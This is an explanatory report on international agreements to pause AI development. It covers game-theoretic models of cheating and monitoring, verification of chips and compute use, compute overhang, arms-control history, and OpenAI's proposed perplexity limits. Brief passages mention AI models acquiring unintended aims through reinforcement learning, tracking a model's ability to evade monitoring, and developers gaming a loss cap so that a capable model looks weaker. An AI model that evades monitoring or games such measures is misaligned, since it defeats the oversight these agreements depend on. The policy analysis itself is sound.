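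| Response to a violation | The other side resumes development and new data centres are destroyed | Sanctions first, then action to disrupt the project |

The choice between the two depends largely on how long a deal between rivals can last. The AI Futures Project calls a complete halt Plan S and thinks even a well-run version might collapse within about a decade, setting off another race. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. If an agreement will probably fail, it makes sense to use the time to develop AI that can help with safety research. MIRI's team considers that a gamble, because the early systems might be unsafe or too weak to solve the problem.

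### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Gan turns the decision to keep or break an agreement into a game. Each country either pauses or secretly advances, and receives one of four payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| Country advances | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

The payoffs come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 and full control of the technology is worth 4, but a country expects only half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing AI costs 0.8. Cooperation is then worth

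0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5,

and a successful breakout is worth

0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

Without monitoring, advancing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a breakout early enough can restart its own programme. Both countries then end up in a race and get 1.0 each. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating stops being attractive when

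p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

Such a low figure is enough because a country that cheats gains only 0.7 over cooperating if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it is caught.

To find out how much monitoring this takes, suppose that inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they discover it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). Setting this equal to 32% gives m × w = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383. In Gan's main case the window is 12 months, so

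monitoring needed = 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.032 discoveries a month.

At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and will spend no more than that on monitoring. Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring costs each country 27, so

most either side will pay for = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 discoveries a month.

The agreement is possible because 0.032 is less than 0.056. After paying for monitoring, each side is left with about 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

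Deterring a rational government from cheating takes much less monitoring than stopping one that is determined to cheat. If a country cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than its rival realised, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take monitoring that made 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate either side would pay for. Even the most monitoring they would pay for would let 51% of breakouts succeed. Governments that feared a single breakout above all else would need cheaper monitoring or a stronger reason to cooperate.

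Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries sign. If one country expects the other to cheat, cheating is worth 1.0 to it, while complying is worth about 0.73, counting the chance that it discovers the other's breakout in time. Monitoring makes it possible for both countries to keep the agreement, but only if each expects the other to keep it.

The threat to restart must also be believable. Fear of catastrophe can lead governments to negotiate, but it can also weaken the threat that holds them to the agreement. In the example, a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. If a race carried a risk of more than about 53% instead of 40%, waiting would be better and the threat would not be believable. This happens when Gan uses the 80% risk from the takeoff model. At that risk, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout during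 the first six months of a pause, until safety research has made a race more survivable.

The window is 12 months only if the follower does little research of its own. In the Gan case that earlier seemed closest to China's, catch-up takes 7.6 months and the monitoring needed rises to 0.050, just below the limit of 0.056. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, catch-up would take 4.4 months and the monitoring needed would be 0.087, which is above the limit, so neither side would agree to it. The window also shrinks as a pause goes on and chips accumulate.

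These numbers illustrate how the terms fit together and aren't estimates of what real governments want. Gan says that the values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence. The model also assumes that every reported violation is real. In practice, a false alarm could restart a race even if no one had broken the agreement.

The game also assumes that the leader loses its position if the follower breaks out and overtakes it. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still finishes the takeoff period first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The game fits better if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it in a war.

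### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement. It divides verification into stopping the misuse of chips at monitored sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding chips that a country has hidden. Most of the proposals focus on monitored sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

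Tracking new chips is the easiest part of verifying an agreement because few companies make them or their main components. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, for example. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a licensed data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could stop production.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Using public sources, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings that house about 15%, though it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

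The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. At today's numbers, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, more than eight times as many as the trillion-parameter training run needs. Alexander reports that, by the project's calculation, a secret programme of that size would take more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. Hidden chips are therefore a smaller danger to Plan A, which is meant to finish in about that time, than to a decades-long halt.

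Satellites can find large data centres without the other country's permission, mainly from their cooling equipment. This method is reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Electricity records can reveal a large, constant demand for power, but only if utilities cooperate, and factories and cryptocurrency mines can have similar demand.

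Satellites protect an agreement better when its limit on training compute is higher. A site with 10,000 H100s would need almost a year for the training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which leaves time for other methods to detect it. The same site would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. A stricter limit keeps AI weaker, but inspectors have to find much smaller sites to enforce it.

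### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to account for this use. A data centre records every task its chips perform, inspectors confirm that the records are accurate, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

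Inspectors can confirm the records by rerunning a small sample of the tasks and comparing the results. If an operator hides a training run behind 500 false records and inspectors check a random 1% of all records, the chance that they miss every false one is less than 1%. This works only if the records cover everything the chips did, so inspectors also need sensors on the data centre's network and power supply.

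Another approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than a model sends out when it answers questions in text. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could build such limits with small changes to existing equipment. But developers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so the limits may become less effective.

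Chips could also be designed to report the computations they run. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists changes to chip design among the most promising options. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips, and estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test. The processor would have to resist tampering by a government that physically possesses the chip.

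| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Who owns most chips | Usable now |
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Satellites | Where large data centres are | Usable now |
| Electricity records | Which sites draw large, constant power | Usable now, if utilities cooperate |
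| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and forbidden research | Usable now |
| Re-running tasks and limiting data exchange | Whether a known site is training a forbidden model | In development, with early pilots |
| Secure reports from chips | What each chip did, without an inspector present | Needs more development and new or modified hardware |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. Work has since begun on hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that re-runs tasks from one rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot is still far from being able to monitor a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips while its owner tries to deceive it.

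Closer physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors could live near a data centre, watch its chips and, if they weren't satisfied, insist that the operator switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for known sites. It would also disrupt hospitals, banks and other ordinary users that rely on the same chips.

The verification technology itself is expected to cost little. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the first round of hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

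### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

People may reveal a secret project that sensors miss. Such a project needs engineers, builders and managers, any of whom might talk. Governments can reward and protect whistleblowers, interview researchers and use their own spies. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to work, and arms control agreements have used both before. These methods are weakest in countries where people risk prison for talking to foreigners. They are also less effective against small projects, which involve fewer people who could talk.

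To verify its research ban, MIRI's draft treaty would rely heavily on tracking people, because research leaves less physical evidence than a data centre. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, few enough for governments to track. They also propose checking permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. A new idea can fit on a page, though, so a ban on research will be harder to verify than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that published work on verification could help people evade it.

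Several imperfect detection methods can be enough when combined. If two independent methods each had an 18% chance of revealing a breakout within 12 months, the chance that at least one would reveal it is about 33%, slightly more than Gan's example requires. Real methods aren't fully independent, because a government that hides a project from satellites will probably also hide it from its own utility inspectors.

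### Inspections that expose secrets

Inspection can also endanger the country that allows it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what they see may also help their government defeat that country. If the inspection needed to reveal cheating would also expose too many secrets, both sides prefer to keep arming.

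Verifying an AI agreement could expose many secrets. An inspector who checks that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model might learn a company's algorithms or see its customers' data. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the same chips. A rival that has considered sabotage could also use a complete list of data centres to choose targets.

As Katzke and Futerman explain, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later linked how severe this problem is to two features of a technology. Inspectors have to look more closely if peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets if the technology is used throughout the economy and military. AI has both features, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

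Gan's game counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring, not the loss of secrets. In the example, each country is about 0.64 better off under the agreement than in a race, after paying for monitoring. If inspections exposed secrets worth more than that to either side, that side would refuse the agreement, even though the monitoring would deter cheating.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an exception because a race to build it would be so dangerous for both sides. Governments that understood this would accept inspections that revealed more than they liked. Gan's game supports the point to some extent. If the risk from a race rose from 40% to 50%, each side could lose secrets worth about 1.06 and still prefer the agreement. But this helps only if both governments believe in the danger. If the risk were slightly higher, the threat to restart would also no longer be credible.

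Inspectors may also be able to verify compliance while learning fewer secrets. Under the nuclear treaty New START, a country could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that AI treaties would probably face a similar need to protect sensitive information. It also predicts that governments would accept less costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, as long as they give AI security a lower priority.

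The equivalent for AI would be a check that gives a yes or no answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices record a data centre's network traffic and a sealed facility re-runs samples of the work, releasing only a result in a format that both sides agreed in advance. Neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment, because the system relies on repeated calculations, physical guards and simple analogue parts that both sides can examine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could report how much compute a developer used, or let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights.

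These designs suit large data centres better than weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, finds that even under pessimistic assumptions, some agreements could be verified using calculations that protect private information. But it expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. For this reason, the understanding between Trump and Xi about human involvement in military decisions would be hard to verify, while verifying a cap on large training runs might be feasible.

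Plan A proposes requiring companies to publish their algorithms, so that inspectors would have no secret algorithms to steal. However, the leader would give up more than the follower, and customer data and military work would still need protection.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any such system can work without trust, as Plan A's supporters hope it can. Each country would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and trust its rival not to use inspections for spying. Better technology can reduce some of these worries, and a government with its own satellites and spies can check some declarations itself. Technology is less able to answer Friedman's other objection, that monitoring can reveal when a country has broken an agreement but can't give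 it a reason to stay in one as its leaders and relative power change.

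## What happens to a pause while computing power keeps growing

If chip factories keep running during a pause, the resulting overhang makes the pause riskier. Developers could use the accumulated chips to advance very quickly once the pause ends, and a country that cheats would need less and less time to catch up.

### How fast development could restart

Suppose every developer pauses for two years while its compute doubles every six months. Compute is now growing at close to that pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects that the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic will grow about fourfold in a year. After two years, each developer would have 16 times as much compute. If, as Gan assumes, a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, research would restart at four times its old speed.

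Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion to the paper on agreements, works out how a pause changes the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. If a pause of p months comes at the start of that period, Gan's numbers give

end of takeoff = 12 × log₂(2^(p ÷ 12) + 1.83),

counted in months from the start of the pause.

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Research speed at restart | Time from restart to end of takeoff | Total delay |
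|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 1 times | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 4 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 8 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

The two-year pause delays the end of takeoff by only about a year, and progress that would have taken 18 months then takes six and a half months. Researchers would have about a third of the usual time to study each new generation of models, and governments would have about a third of the usual time to respond.

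Whether a faster restart is more dangerous depends on how much of the danger comes from using capable models and how much from building stronger ones. Gan treats the danger from use as adding up each month and the danger from building as adding up with each step forward. After a faster restart, developers spend fewer months at each capability level, while the danger of each step stays the same. For a single developer, a 12-month pause at the start therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises that chance, because a more dangerous model stays in use while the developer waits.

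This result does not hold if faster development makes each step more dangerous. If doubling the speed of development quadrupled the monthly danger from new models, developers going four times as fast would face 16 times the monthly danger for a quarter of the time, so the total danger would be four times as high. Gan accepts that this could happen and identifies it as the worry behind the overhang argument.

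Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the argument to Plan A, which holds back software while data centres grow. Under the plan, compute rises about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a runaway advance in AI about five times as fast. By that estimate, an advance that would have taken a year with 2030 compute would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Gan's square-root rule would give about five weeks for 2033 and four days for 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement barred them from using, and a country that left could adopt them all at once.

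Forethought concedes that how much risk the plan adds depends on what would have happened without it. If an unrestricted takeoff would almost certainly end in disaster, a faster one adds little risk. If a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual and fairly safe, the stored chips could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

### Whether progress catches up after a pause

The history of other technologies offers little support for the fear that a pause would end in a sudden jump. In a survey for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth later brought progress back to that trend. Heninger found no clear example.

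The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted a long series of records in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years without quite returning to the old trend. Progress in optical cables also stalled and then caught up, but a technical problem with the cables themselves caused that stall.

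Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, when biologists ended their 1974 ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that might stay closed. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the technology's main input, which then improves more slowly.

The survey is weak evidence about AI because few technologies have faced a ban that governments later lifted. American alcohol prohibition was one such ban, but Heninger couldn't find good data on production costs before and after it. The naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s may be another, though World War II explains much of the shipbuilding that followed.

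A reader of the survey replied that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, but the bottleneck for AI might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record fits this reply, since the catch-up came after a vital input had kept improving for other customers. AI chips also have other customers, since most AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, as Epoch AI's title indicates. Companies would still want chips to run existing models, though demand would probably fall somewhat because they build so many data centres partly in the expectation of better models.

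AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a jump also requires the limit to end suddenly or developers to evade it. Governments could reduce the danger by raising the limit gradually or replacing it with safety tests. Even if the limit ended suddenly, developers might not use all their new compute well. They learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and they use the income, data and AI tools from current models to build the next. A pause interrupts this learning, so a full return to the old trend is unlikely.

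Developers can also use the stored compute for safety. After a year's pause, a developer needs only an eighth of its chips, instead of half, to match its original pace of development. Gan considers a developer that spends the year entirely on safety research, then returns to the old pace and uses the spare chips for more safety work. Its chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, and a developer with impatient rivals would find it hard to keep to the old pace.

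What a developer does during a pause matters at least as much as how long the pause lasts. Gan finds that when the leader pauses for 12 months while a follower keeps racing, a 29% risk remains if the leader moves its research compute to safety, compared with 71% if it uses that compute to serve customers.

### Limiting training or limiting chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would block training runs above agreed thresholds. A training cap by itself restricts how developers use their chips but not how many they have. Chips therefore accumulate, and the largest run a country could start after leaving the agreement grows every month. A cap on chip production slows that growth directly.

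Slower growth in compute would probably slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. This relationship would not hold if AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips.

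A production cap also takes longer to undo. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and gives examples of very large data centres that take two to five years to build. A country that left the agreement would at first have only the chips it already had.

Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first, partly because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could build more chips if the limit proved unnecessary, but if they let chips accumulate and regretted it, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories. However, developers who can't add chips will try to advance through better algorithms, which leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. They might also turn to smaller models that reason in a form people can't read, instead of larger ones that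 could write out their reasoning in ordinary language.

According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, Plan A limits production by capping growth in robots and compute at fourfold a year, and this cap would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Compute could still double every six months, which would allow the build-up in the two-year example. In Forethought's figures for the scenario, compute grows more slowly after 2034, by a factor of about 1.25 to 2 each year.

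### Less time to answer a breach

Growing compute can weaken an agreement even while both sides comply with it. In Gan's agreement game, the threat to restart deters cheating only if a country can detect a breakout and respond before its rival catches up. During the pause, the follower's models remain six months behind the leader's, but each month the follower has more chips it could use to close that gap in secret.

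| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed, in discoveries a month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Dividing the 0.383 from the earlier calculation by the most that either side will pay for gives the shortest catch-up time at which the agreement still works:

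0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. Gan describes this by saying that agreements have a clock.

Inspectors therefore have to work faster as a pause goes on. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret programme are in time if it begins at the start of the pause, but if it begins a year later, they discover it more than a month after the follower has caught up. If the leader also needs two months to restart its own research, the agreement can last only until month 10.9.

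The cost of monitoring has a large effect on how long cooperation can last. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can continue until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries have no reason to sign. The growth rate of compute matters about as much. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation can last only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

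These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. With the 80% risk from the takeoff simulations, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also assumes that a pause does not affect chip investment. If a pause discouraged investment, as Heninger would expect, the time to respond would shrink more slowly, or not at all if neither country added chips.

Plan A would have to hold for much longer than any of these limits. Rodriguez and Cox note that its five-year pause could continue indefinitely if researchers still can't make more powerful systems safe. Forethought doubts that leaders would carry out the plan's threat to destroy a cheater's data centres, because they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots that most of the economy had come to depend on. If a runaway advance takes two weeks, a few days of hesitation could let the cheater succeed.

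### What matched safety research adds

An agreement can last longer if it commits both countries to the same safety research. Without that commitment, the follower in Gan's simulations learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower matched the leader's effort, the risk remaining after a 36-month joint pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the agreement game, where the risk under cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is now worth

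(1 − 0.068) × 3 − 0.2 = 2.6

instead of 2.5. A successful breakout still brings 3.2, so cheating is less tempting. Both countries will also pay more for monitoring because they have more to protect. Together these changes reduce the catch-up time the agreement needs from 6.89 months to 5.44, and cooperation can last until month 25.5.

Inspectors might struggle to verify this commitment. In the companion paper, Gan notes that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research than to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. A country could describe work on stronger models as safety work. The extra months also disappear if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

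### Why near equals find it harder to agree

Gan's main follower does its own research as if it had less than 2% of the leader's compute. In the next table, the follower has more compute but is still six months behind. In every row except the last, it also learns less from the leader, so that it starts at the same speed.

| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which cooperation works |
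|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 months | Never |

A follower that depends on diffusion slows down as it approaches a paused leader, but one with plenty of chips does not, and its advantage grows as it adds more chips.

If the leader and follower have equal compute, an agreement is therefore impossible at the baseline monitoring cost. Halving that cost makes one possible by lowering the minimum catch-up time from 6.89 months to 3.45, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months. A longer lead can also make an agreement possible. Without diffusion, the leader would have to be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with the same compute, but only 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter as much.

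If the countries are also level in capability, a cheater moves ahead at once. Whether the agreement lasts then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months' full-speed progress is enough, cooperation never works. If it takes 12 months' progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4. A production cap that made compute double every 12 months instead of every six would extend that to about 22 months, by the same formula.

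### Whether the weaker side would accept staying behind

Unequal compute can make an agreement easier to keep. A country with few chips needs longer to benefit from cheating, so its rival can wait for good evidence before ending its own pause. Chip controls could therefore support an agreement, and a deal that evened out computing power could be harder to keep.

Plan A would considerably narrow the American lead over China. According to Forethought, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. The United States would go from having ten times as much compute as China to less than twice as much, and publishing algorithms would remove most of its advantage in methods. Forethought worries mainly that China could then win a race if the deal collapsed. Gan's results suggest that the same changes could also make a collapse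 more likely.

But the weaker country has to sign too, and it may refuse terms that keep it behind. Gan's game models part of this problem by varying the share of control over the technology that each country expects, which is normally half. If the leader expects 60%, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so the agreement can last only until month 2.9. If the follower expects 55%, the agreement can last until month 25.7.

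Gan doesn't link these shares to compute, but a country with far more chips would probably expect a larger share of control. The gap in chips would then give the follower a motive to cheat, as well as giving the leader time to respond. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

Negotiators could give the weaker side fewer chips but a generous share of the profits, access to models and an equal vote on when to end the pause. They could also ask both countries to cut their compute by the same proportion, which would preserve the ratio between them. The philosopher Toby Ord mentions matched reductions as an option in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

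China might still see a fixed ratio as another attempt to hold it back, after it has spent more than a decade trying to end its dependence on foreign chips. Japan eventually left the naval treaties that had limited it to a smaller fleet. China might more readily accept a gap that narrowed on an agreed schedule. But the two countries would then approach equality late in the pause, when each would already have the least time to respond to cheating.

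## How agreements can redirect a race or spread the technology

Arms control agreements have both redirected races and spread dangerous technology. A treaty has to define what it limits, so governments and companies can comply and still compete in everything else. An agreement can also spread dangerous technology if the leading side has to share some of it to get the other side to sign.

### Battleships and missiles

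Five naval powers ended a costly battleship race with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five also agreed not to start building new ones for ten years, with few exceptions.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies treated the maximum size as a standard design and competed in numbers. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927. A second treaty finally limited the number of heavy cruisers in 1930, to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

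The 1922 treaty capped aircraft carriers far above what any navy then had. It also allowed navies to finish some unwanted battleship and battlecruiser hulls as carriers. Japan built the *Akagi* and *Kaga* this way, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The treaty still saved money. Britain paid about £7.5 million for the battleship *Nelson* and about £2 million for a heavy cruiser. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to $330 million in 1923, though some of that drop came from demobilisation after the First World War. The treaty also eased the rivalry between the three largest navies for about a decade. Navies were already experimenting with carriers, so they would probably have built them anyway, though more slowly.

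SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years but didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. By the US Defense Department's count, American strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 at the start of 1979, and Soviet ones from about 2,500 to 5,000.

Putting more warheads on each missile can make a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, neither side has enough warheads to destroy all of the other's silos. With three, an attacker could target every silo with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple warheads more carefully.

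The United States had begun to deploy multiple warheads in 1970, before the freeze, so the freeze didn't cause this build-up. It did stop a rapid growth in Soviet launchers. A companion treaty limited missile defences, which reduced both sides' reason to add even more warheads. But no treaty limit on the two countries' total warheads took effect until the 1990s, by which time they had built thousands more.

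### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit on AI that could redirect competition in a similar way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text, and base shared safety standards partly on the result. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is

loss = average of −ln(p),

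where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that gives the right token a typical probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

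Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the main passage of OpenAI's proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

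Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that it misses whatever a model learns later, through reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

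| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap would have done little to slow the company in those years. It would do more now, because pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

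Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while it stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

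Even honest developers might produce figures that can't be compared. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 600 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit. This seems fixable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test, and it could measure loss per character.

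The third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give a model aims its developers didn't intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A cap could therefore slow AI without making it safer. Nobody has measured the real numbers, but suppose, as an invented example, that AI improves by 10 points a year, 6 from pretraining and 4 from reinforcement learning, and that each point from reinforcement learning adds twice as much danger as a point from pretraining. The yearly danger is 6 + (2 × 4) = 14. A cap then stops progress in pretraining, and companies move staff and chips to reinforcement learning. If they get 6 points a year from it, progress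 slows by 40% but the yearly danger falls only to 12. If they get 8 points, progress slows by 20% and the yearly danger rises to 16.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap because it would slow development and companies could later extend it to other kinds of progress. But they warn that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms human researchers. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they couldn't yet use, creating an overhang of methods instead of chips. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into those methods as well.

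Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of the development work deserve as much attention as performance. Several measures would be harder to evade than one, but they would also give companies more definitions to argue about.

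Limits on compute have a similar gap. The usual threshold for extra government scrutiny is 10²⁶ operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Yet Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than that. Better methods let the company stay below the threshold, whether or not it was trying to.

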